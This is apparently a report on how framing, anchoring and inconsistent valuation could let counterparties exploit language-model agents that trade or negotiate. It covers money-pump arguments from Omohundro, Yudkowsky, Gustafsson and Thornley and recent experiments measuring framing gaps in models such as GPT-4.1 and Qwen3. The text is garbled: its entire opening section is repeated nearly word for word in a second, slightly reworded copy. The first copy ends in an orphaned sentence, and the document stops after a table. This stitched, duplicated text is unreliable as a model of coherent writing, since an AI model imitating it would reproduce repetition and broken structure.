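# Framing, anchoring and inconsistent valuation in language-model agents that trade or negotiate

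## What framing, anchoring and inconsistent valuation are, and how they could cost an agent money

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions for a person or firm, such as making offers or payments. That person or firm is its principal, and the other side of a deal, which may be a person, a firm or another agent, is its counterparty. An agent's choices in a trade should depend on the goods, the principal's wishes and what the agent knows about the market. Framing effects make those choices also depend on the wording of an offer, anchoring effects on a number that came up earlier, and order effects on an option's place in a list. An agent subject to these effects can put two different values on the same thing, and a counterparty may be able to profit from the difference.

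### Framing, anchoring and order effects

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently, such as in terms of gains or losses, changes what someone chooses. Suppose one filling station advertises a tank of fuel at 100 dollars with 3 dollars off for cash, and another advertises it at 97 dollars with a 3-dollar surcharge for cards. At both stations, the tank costs 97 dollars in cash and 100 by card. A driver who would pay by card at the first station but look for a cash machine at the second shows a framing effect.

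Anchoring occurs when a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate, offer or price toward it more than the information it carries justifies. A buyer can usually learn something from an asking price, so some pull is reasonable. But if a buyer knows that twenty bicycles of the same model and condition sold last month for about 200 dollars each, one more seller's asking price adds almost no information. If that buyer still offers 190 dollars to a seller who asks 300, and only 160 to a seller who asks 210, most of the 30-dollar gap is anchoring.

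An order effect occurs when a choice changes because the options appear in a different order or arrive at different times, even though the options themselves are the same. For example, a shopper picks the first of three kettles on a web page. When the page reloads with the same kettles but a different one at the top, the shopper picks that one instead.

The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) they spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number at hand and adjust too little. Order can supply the starting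 point. Students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave 512. (The answer is 40,320.)

In their 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same two programmes were described by the number of deaths, 22% chose it. People tended to avoid risk when the wording made the outcomes look like gains and to seek it when the wording made them look like losses.

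### What a shifted price costs

To see what such effects could cost, suppose a seller's cost for an item is 40 dollars and a buyer values it at 60. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The prices in between form the bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement. A trade anywhere in that range creates a surplus of 20 dollars, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how they split it. At 55 dollars, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5.

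In this example, an agent is buying an item worth 60 dollars to its principal and 40 to the seller. If a high opening price moves the settlement from 50 to 55, the principal's gain falls from 10 to 5 and the seller gains the other 5. The principal still does better than with no deal. But if the opening price raises the agent's estimate of the item's value so that it agrees to 63, the principal loses 3 dollars compared with not buying. A low anchor can also prevent a good deal. An agent that saw a price of 35 somewhere may reject 55 as too expensive, and the two sides then lose the 20 dollars they would have gained between them.

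Valuations can also differ between buying and selling. An agent's willingness to pay is the most it would pay to get an item, and its willingness to accept is the least it would take to give the item up. An agent that would pay at most $50 for a concert ticket but would not sell the same ticket for less than $80 misses some worthwhile trades. A counterparty cannot use this gap to take the agent's money through repeated trades, because the agent neither buys nor sells at prices between $50 and $80. The opposite gap is more dangerous. If one description of the ticket gets the agent to pay $80 and another gets it to sell for $50, a counterparty who controls the description can repeatedly sell it the ticket and buy it back, keeping $30 each time.

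### The money pump

That last scheme is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with the goods it started with and less money. The best-known version relies only on circular preferences, with no change of wording. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar each time to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 dollars.

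| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and 1 dollar | C | 99 |
| Second | C and 1 dollar | B | 98 |
| Third | B and 1 dollar | A | 97 |

Every swap was an improvement by the agent's own ranking, yet the agent holds A again and is 3 dollars poorer. The counterparty can now repeat the first offer.

Circular preferences arise easily when options differ in two respects. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a candidate choosing among a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate would give up 500 dollars to move up one rank, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the 1,000-dollar difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. A dean who knows this can charge 20 dollars for each change of contract, and after three changes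 the candidate is back at the original offer and has lost 60 dollars.

Attitudes to risk can produce a pump without any circle among the prizes. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. The two choices conflict, because the second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a coin toss in front of it. Write *u* for how much a person values each outcome. The first choice means that

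*u*(1 million) > 0.9 *u*(5 million) + 0.1 *u*(0).

Halve both sides and add 0.5 *u*(0), and the result is

0.5 *u*(1 million) + 0.5 *u*(0) > 0.45 *u*(5 million) + 0.55 *u*(0),

which is the reverse of the second choice. To turn the conflict into a loss, Yudkowsky sets a switch to the 1-million gamble and announces a coin toss that will decide whether the gamble takes place at all. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the 5-million gamble. If the toss goes the right way, the 1 million is now a certainty for anyone whose switch is in the first position, so the person pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same gamble for nothing.

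Similarly, a Dutch book is a set of bets at an agent's own stated probabilities that loses the agent money whatever happens. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of a predictor's wealth that such a scheme can extract.

### From exploitation to correction

Some writers on AI have predicted from these examples that inconsistent agents will not stay inconsistent, because inconsistency costs them money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued early on, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers.

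Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, defines an agent as exploited if it loses resources without any compensating benefit by its own values. Other agents have an incentive to find its irrationalities and take its money, so dealing with them pushes it toward rational behaviour, much as competing species put pressure on each other's weaknesses. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an agent that pays to go in circles follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would have done strictly better. So if a highly capable system does not visibly waste resources like this, observers can expect its behaviour to look like expected-utility maximisation.

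For agents that trade, the argument comes down to five steps:

1. The agent is inconsistent.
2. Someone could profit from the inconsistency.
3. Someone does.
4. The agent, or somebody responsible for it, notices the loss.
5. The agent or its developer removes the cause.

In this report, exploitation means a counterparty's gain from an agent's inconsistency, whether the counterparty planned it or found it by trial and error. Correction means any change to the model, its instructions or its market that removes an inconsistency or stops it from costing the agent money.

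The third step doesn't always follow from the second. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, points out that an agent that is exploitable in theory need not be exploited much in practice. Somebody has to discover the circle, own or obtain all three items, and make the offers in the right order. Counterparties also have limited computing power. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a method called logical induction, which puts prices on mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Perfectly consistent prices would require knowing all the proofs, so the method has to meet a weaker condition, that no trader with bounded risk and a realistic limit on computation can make unlimited profits from its prices. An inconsistency that no actual counterparty can find costs the agent nothing, so it creates no pressure to remove it.

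Omohundro partly accepted this, saying that markets and evolution can put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He made a stronger prediction about systems that inspect and rewrite themselves, which he expected to look for every possible vulnerability and remove it if doing so did not take too many resources. An agent that buys office supplies for a firm does not ordinarily rewrite its own code, so the fifth step falls mostly to the developer, the principal or the marketplace, and they will act only on losses they can see.

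### Avoiding the pump without becoming consistent

The main objection is to the last step. An agent that notices a money pump can stop the loss by refusing some trades or planning ahead, without acquiring a single utility function. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes this objection. Much of the discussion relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires the rankings to chain together. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third option into both options leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of a much worse or much better outcome never overturns a preference. The theorem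 isn't about losing money, so deriving the axioms from money pumps takes further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid being exploited. For example, an agent might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. This is different from a tie, because adding a dollar to the egg would break a tie but does not settle this comparison. A counterparty could offer to swap the agent's egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose a dollar. It can prevent this by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every pump of this type, without ever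 making it act against a preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can reason back from the later ones to the earlier. The agent still cannot rank the egg against the album, so no utility function describes its preferences.

The A, B and C circle is a harder case, because those preferences are not transitive and Thornley's proof does not cover them. In the simple version, an agent can still avoid going around the circle by planning ahead. Suppose it knows that all three offers in the table are coming. It can foresee that if it accepted the second offer and held B, it would then pay to return to A, having spent 3 dollars in total. It prefers to stop at C, so it pays 1 dollar for C and declines the rest. A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of working before it answers, might work this out, while a conversational model,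 which answers directly, might consider each offer separately.

Gustafsson shows, however, that a cleverer counterparty can exploit the agent's foresight. In his Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds A and the counterparty first asks for a dollar to go away. If the agent refuses, the counterparty will offer B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent reasons backwards. It prefers C to A, so it would accept the offer of C. Turning down B would therefore leave it with C, and since it prefers B to C, it would take B. So refusing to pay at the start means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A minus a dollar to B. It pays the dollar, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three times.

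The agent could plan to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan even when it would otherwise prefer to deviate, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that when the last offer arrives, the agent prefers C to A and has no remaining reason to honour the plan. He makes the same objection to policies of Thornley's type. In forum comments on one such proposal, he called it a form of resolute choice and argued that an option the agent turned down earlier should not concern it once that option is no longer available, which in effect treats the missed opportunity as a sunk cost.

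I find no way to read this reply as a prediction, and Gustafsson did not offer it as one.

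## What framing, anchoring and inconsistent valuation are, and how they could cost an agent money

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions for someone, such as making offers or payments. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the person, firm or other agent on the other side of a deal is its counterparty. An agent's choices in a trade should depend on the goods, the principal's wishes and what the agent knows about the market. Framing effects make those choices also depend on how an offer is worded, anchoring effects on a number that came up earlier, and order effects on an option's place in a list. An agent subject to these effects can put two different values on the same thing, and a counterparty may be able to profit from the difference.

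### Framing, anchoring and order effects

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes in different words, such as gains or losses, changes what someone chooses. Suppose one filling station advertises a tank of fuel at 100 dollars with 3 dollars off for cash, and another advertises it at 97 dollars with a 3-dollar surcharge for cards. At both stations, the tank costs 97 dollars in cash and 100 dollars by card. A driver who pays by card at the first station but looks for a cash machine at the second shows a framing effect.

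Anchoring occurs when an earlier number shifts a later estimate, offer or price more than the information it carries justifies. An asking price usually does tell a buyer something, so some influence is reasonable. But suppose a buyer knows that twenty bicycles of the same model and condition sold last month for about 200 dollars each, so one more seller's asking price adds almost no information. If the buyer still offers 190 dollars to a seller who asks 300, and only 160 to a seller who asks 210, most of the 30-dollar gap is anchoring.

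An order effect occurs when the position or arrival time of an option changes what someone chooses, even though the options themselves stay the same. For example, a shopper picks the top kettle of three on a web page, and when the page reloads with the same kettles in a different order, the shopper again picks the one on top.

The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) they spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number at hand and adjust too little. Order can supply the starting point. Students with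 five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave 512. (The answer is 40,320.)

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, only 22% did. People tended to avoid risk when the wording made the outcomes look like gains and to seek it when the wording made them look like losses.

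### What a shifted price costs

To see what such effects could cost an agent, suppose a seller's cost for an item is 40 dollars and a buyer values it at 60. These amounts are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The prices in between form the bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement. A trade anywhere in that range creates a surplus of 20 dollars, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines only how the two split it. At 55 dollars, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5.

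If an agent is buying for the principal and a high opening price moves the settlement from 50 to 55 dollars, the principal's gain falls from 10 dollars to 5 and the seller collects the difference. The principal still does better than with no deal. But if the opening price changes the agent's estimate of what the item is worth, so that it agrees to 63, the principal loses 3 dollars compared with walking away. A low anchor can also prevent a deal. An agent that saw a price of 35 somewhere may reject 55 as too expensive, and then neither side gets any of the 20 dollars.

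An agent can also value an item differently when buying and selling. Its willingness to pay is the most it would pay to get the item, and its willingness to accept is the least it would take to give the item up. An agent that would pay at most $50 for a concert ticket, but would not sell the same ticket for less than $80, misses some worthwhile trades. This gap doesn't let others drain its money, because the agent doesn't trade at prices between $50 and $80. The reverse gap does. If one description of the ticket gets the agent to pay $80 and another gets it to sell for $50, a counterparty who controls the description can sell it the ticket, buy it back, and keep $30 each time.

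### The money pump

That last scheme is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with the goods it started with but less money. The best-known version relies on circular preferences and needs no change of wording. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 dollars.

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Cash left |
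|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and 1 dollar | C | 99 |
| Second | C and 1 dollar | B | 98 |
| Third | B and 1 dollar | A | 97 |

The agent ranked each item it received above the one it gave up, yet it holds A again and has 3 dollars less. The counterparty can repeat the first offer.

Circular preferences arise easily when options differ in two respects. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) imagines a candidate choosing among a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate would accept a slightly lower salary to move up one rank, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the 1,000-dollar pay difference outweighs the difference in rank. A dean who knows this can charge 20 dollars for each change of contract, and after three changes the candidate has the original offer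 again and has lost 60 dollars.

Attitudes to risk can produce a pump without any circle among the prizes. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90% chance of 5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. The two choices conflict, because the second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a coin toss in front of it. Write *u* for how much a person values each outcome. The first choice means that

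*u*(1 million) > 0.9 *u*(5 million) + 0.1 *u*(0).

Halve both sides and add 0.5 *u*(0), and the result is

0.5 *u*(1 million) + 0.5 *u*(0) > 0.45 *u*(5 million) + 0.55 *u*(0),

which is the reverse of the second choice. To turn the conflict into a loss, Yudkowsky sets a switch to the 1-million gamble and announces a coin toss that will decide whether the gamble takes place at all. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the 5-million gamble. If the toss goes the right way, the first position of the switch now means a certain 1 million, so the person pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same result for nothing.

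Similarly, a Dutch book is a set of bets at an agent's own stated probabilities that loses the agent money whatever happens. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of a predictor's wealth that this type of scheme can extract.

### From exploitation to correction

Some writers on AI have predicted from these examples that inconsistent agents will not stay inconsistent, because inconsistency costs them money. In an early version of this argument, *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers.

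Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, defines exploitation as a loss of resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. Omohundro argues that other agents have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, so dealing with them pushes it toward rational behaviour, much as competing species put pressure on each other's weaknesses. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that pays to end up where it started follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would have done strictly better. So if a highly capable system does not visibly waste resources like this, observers can expect its behaviour to look at least roughly like expected-utility maximisation. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the worked examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs.

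For agents that trade, the argument comes down to five steps:

1. The agent is inconsistent.
2. Someone could profit from the inconsistency.
3. Someone does.
4. The agent, or somebody responsible for it, notices the loss.
5. The agent or its developer removes the cause.

Exploitation here means a counterparty gaining from a trading agent's inconsistency, whether by design or by trial and error. Correction means any change to the model, its instructions or its market that removes the inconsistency or stops it from costing the agent money.

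The third step doesn't necessarily follow from the second. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, points out that an agent may be exploitable in theory but lose little in practice. Somebody has to discover the circle, obtain the items, and make the offers in the right order. Counterparties also have limited computing power. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes logical induction, a method for pricing mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Perfectly consistent prices would require knowing all the proofs, so the method has to meet a weaker condition, that no trader with bounded risk and a realistic limit on computation can make unlimited profits from its prices. If no actual counterparty can find an inconsistency, it costs the agent nothing in trade and creates no pressure to remove it.

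Omohundro accepted part of this, saying that markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He made a stronger prediction about systems that inspect and rewrite themselves, which he said would consider every possible vulnerability and remove it unless doing so took too many resources. An agent that buys office supplies for a firm does not ordinarily rewrite its own code, so the fifth step falls mostly to the developer, the principal or the marketplace. They will act only on losses that they can see.

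### Avoiding the pump without becoming consistent

An agent that notices a money pump can stop the loss by refusing some trades or planning ahead, without acquiring a single utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) makes this the main objection to the money-pump argument. Much of the discussion rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of a much worse or much better outcome never reverses a preference.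 The theorem is not about losing money, so deriving the axioms from money pumps requires further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

Thornley challenges the assumption of completeness with the example of an agent that cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. The two are not tied, because adding a dollar to the egg would break a tie but does not settle this comparison. A counterparty could offer to swap the agent's egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump of this type and never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that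 its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason back from later trades to earlier ones. The agent still cannot rank the egg against the album, so no utility function describes its preferences.

The A, B and C circle is a harder case because those preferences are not transitive, so Thornley's proof does not cover them. In the discussion under the essay, Thornley agreed that an agent with circular preferences is liable to lose out. In the simple version, though, an agent can avoid the loss by planning ahead. Suppose it knows that all three offers in the table are coming. It pays 1 dollar for C, which it prefers to A, and declines the rest because it foresees that once it held B, it would pay to return to A and end up there with 3 dollars gone. A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of working before it answers, might manage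 this, while a conversational model, which answers directly, might take each offer as it comes.

Gustafsson shows, however, that a cleverer counterparty can exploit an agent that plans ahead. In his Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds A, and the counterparty first asks for a payment, say a dollar, to go away. If the agent refuses, the counterparty will offer B for A, and if the agent refuses that too, C for A. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, so it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing to pay at the start would then leave it with B, and since it prefers A minus a dollar to B, it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three proposals.

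The agent could plan to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan even when it would otherwise prefer to deviate, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that when the last offer arrives, the agent prefers C to A and no longer has a reason to follow the plan. In forum comments on a policy like Thornley's, Gustafsson called that policy a form of resolute choice and argued that an option the agent turned down earlier should not matter to it once that option is gone.

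This reply is about what rationality requires. It gives less support to the prediction about AI, which assumes that advanced systems will become consistent. Thornley draws the same distinction. A developer can give a shopping agent a rule against buying back an item for more than it just sold it for, and the rule will save money whether or not following it is rational.

A second reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences can gain by committing to fill the gaps. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) models such an agent as a committee of two choosing a pizza, where either member can veto a swap. One member ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and the other ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if the only way to get from mushroom to pepperoni is through anchovy, the first member vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy,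 and the second vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before trading starts, they can agree that each will give up that veto with some probability, and set the two probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They can then expect pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. If the agent does not fill the gaps itself, its designer or its training may do so.

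Thornley answered in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent that can see the whole sequence of trades will accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without needing to complete its preferences. If the agent cannot see the sequence, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Wentworth replied that real agents may well think ahead and still not know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley responded that they can weigh the possible offers by their probabilities. Another commenter made a related point about circular preferences, which was that the agent gets what it prefers at every swap, so the reason to expect change is that some outside process penalises the losses.

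Pressure toward consistency seems to depend on someone adding up the results over many trades, and a developer or principal is more likely to do that than an agent in the middle of a deal. Even then, the easiest fix may be a rule that stops the loss but leaves the inconsistent preferences in place.

### A pump and a bad price

In a money pump, an agent goes through a series of trades and ends up with the same items it started with, but less money. The loss is clear even if nobody knows what the items are worth, and the counterparty can repeat the trades until the agent runs out of money or somebody intervenes. An ordinary bad price affects a single purchase, as when a buyer pays 58 dollars for an item that a different opening offer would have settled at 52. The buyer still gets the item, and the bargaining range limits the loss on each deal as long as the agent respects its reservation price,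 but the receipt won't show the loss.

A bad price doesn't by itself prove that the agent is inconsistent. Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knew the whole series of offers in advance, because an agent can lose to someone who knows more without reasoning badly. A car dealer who knows about a gearbox fault that buyers don't will profit from most of them, including perfectly consistent ones. To distinguish anchoring from ignorance, an experimenter has to repeat the deal with the same goods and information, changing only the opening number, the wording or the order.

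Most of the evidence on language-model agents concerns bad prices of this sort, which can still add up to large losses. An agent that overpays by 3 dollars on each of 10,000 purchases costs its principal 30,000 dollars, and a rule against buying back what it has sold would not prevent any of that loss.

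## Gain and loss wording in models' risky choices

To test for a framing effect, researchers give a model the same choice in two wordings and compare its answers. Many of these tests build on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 of 600 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving them all. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that everyone does. In both versions, each programme saves 200 people on average.

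The framing gap is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points. It was 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. A negative gap means loss wording made the choices more cautious.

### Why people switch

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) explains the switch. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of a gain is the square root of its size, and the value of a loss is minus the square root of its size. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the safe programme looks better. The loss wording moves the reference point to everyone being alive. The 400 certain deaths are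 then worth −√400, or −20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is a separate part of the theory. It does not cause this switch, because it would multiply the −20 and the −16.3 by the same number. A model with almost no loss aversion can therefore still change its choice with the wording. Language models seem to have little loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the estimates for nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion and the standard estimate for people is about 2.25.

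### Six models and seven information cards

In 2023, Binz and Schulz used short vignettes to find a framing effect in GPT-3, but that model is now many generations old. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested later models and asked whether the effect shrinks when a model can read more before it chooses. Their four scenarios were a disease outbreak, a 600,000-dollar reserve fund, a storm that threatened city equipment and a wildfire. Each had a safe option that saved a third of what was at risk and a gamble that saved everything or nothing. Each also had a second version that stated the same facts in the opposite wording, so that a difference between topics could not be mistaken for an effect of wording.

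Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", that each gave one line about each option. The limit was zero, two, three or four cards. Chandramouli and Gernand ran every combination 30 times, with two paraphrases of each original scenario, and collected 11,519 valid choices. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points for the original and mirrored scenarios, without the paraphrases.

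| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed a gap in the same direction as humans. The gap was usually smaller with cards, but GPT-4o-mini's ended up slightly larger. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided before most of the runs to count a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Two of the 18 results with cards met that standard: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

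The results don't show how much of the improvement came from better-informed choices. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, and the models mostly opened "Worst case" and "Reliability", which restate its risks. A model that tended to gamble under loss wording therefore read mainly arguments for the safe option, which would shrink the gap even if the model stayed just as sensitive to wording. Adding cards also changed the prompt format, since a model then named the cards it wanted before choosing, instead of answering at once. The format stayed the same from two cards to four, and over that range the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

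Chandramouli and Gernand turned off Gemini's thinking step so that all six models answered without extended reasoning. The results therefore provide little evidence about reasoning models.

The effect of wording also varied by topic. Nearly all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with cards came from the outbreak scenario worded as "400 people will die". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs there, and in at least 89 of 90 in every other scenario. The models may have recognised a famous textbook problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. In the reserve fund scenario, the closest to a commercial decision, GPT-4.1 with cards chose the safe option every time under both wordings. GPT-4o-mini chose it in all 90 runs when the outcome was worded as 200,000 dollars preserved, and in 19 of 90 when it was worded as 400,000 dollars lost.

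Small changes in phrasing also affected the results, so a single vignette in a single wording is a poor measure of a model. Across the original scenarios and their two paraphrases, which kept the same numbers and gain or loss wording, the no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. After opening no cards or one, students chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. Students who opened more cards showed no clear difference. But students chose how many cards to open, and they all saw the two gain scenarios before the two loss scenarios, so tiredness or the change of topic could explain part of the pattern.

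### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles. One pair was a choice between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000. Every pair also had a loss version, such as losing 3,500 for certain or taking an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options, the type of explanation they asked for, and whether the gambles were presented as stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This produced 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times.

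The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected payoffs. The conversational models reacted strongly to the order of the options and to the change from gains to losses, while the reasoning models barely reacted to either.

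Comparisons between paired open models suggest that mathematical training causes the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while a related model trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices and estimated that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked almost at random between losses, while the mathematics model almost always took the option it valued more. Matched pairs from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families differed in the same way. For Olmo 3, the difference was present after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages changed little.

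This evidence is limited because the sibling models also differ in how much working they write out before they answer. The conversational version of Olmo 3 started from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, which suggests that further training toward direct answers can undo the effect and that learning the mathematics is not enough.

The finding on gains and losses also needs careful reading, because changing the sign of every payoff tests what psychologists call reflection, which is related to framing but different from it. Losing 3,500 is a different outcome from gaining 3,500, whereas framing changes only how an outcome is described. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice between the two versions. An agent that maximises expected payoff does this by taking the gamble on gains, which is worth 4,000 on average, and the certain loss of 3,500 when the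 gamble would lose 4,000 on average. Someone who follows prospect theory takes the certain gain and gambles on the loss, which also earns a perfect score. A model that picks the certain option both times scores zero. This scoring may be why people looked less sensitive to framing than conversational models did, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. The close match between reasoning models and the expected-payoff agent is better evidence that those models were doing the arithmetic.

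Other evidence partly supports the division. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were less affected by framing than other models, though they did no better on other biases.

### When reasoning models are swayed too

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found no such division. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same expected value, and each model answered 25 times per wording. The table combines the results from all five configurations.

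| Scenario | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | 30 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −3 |
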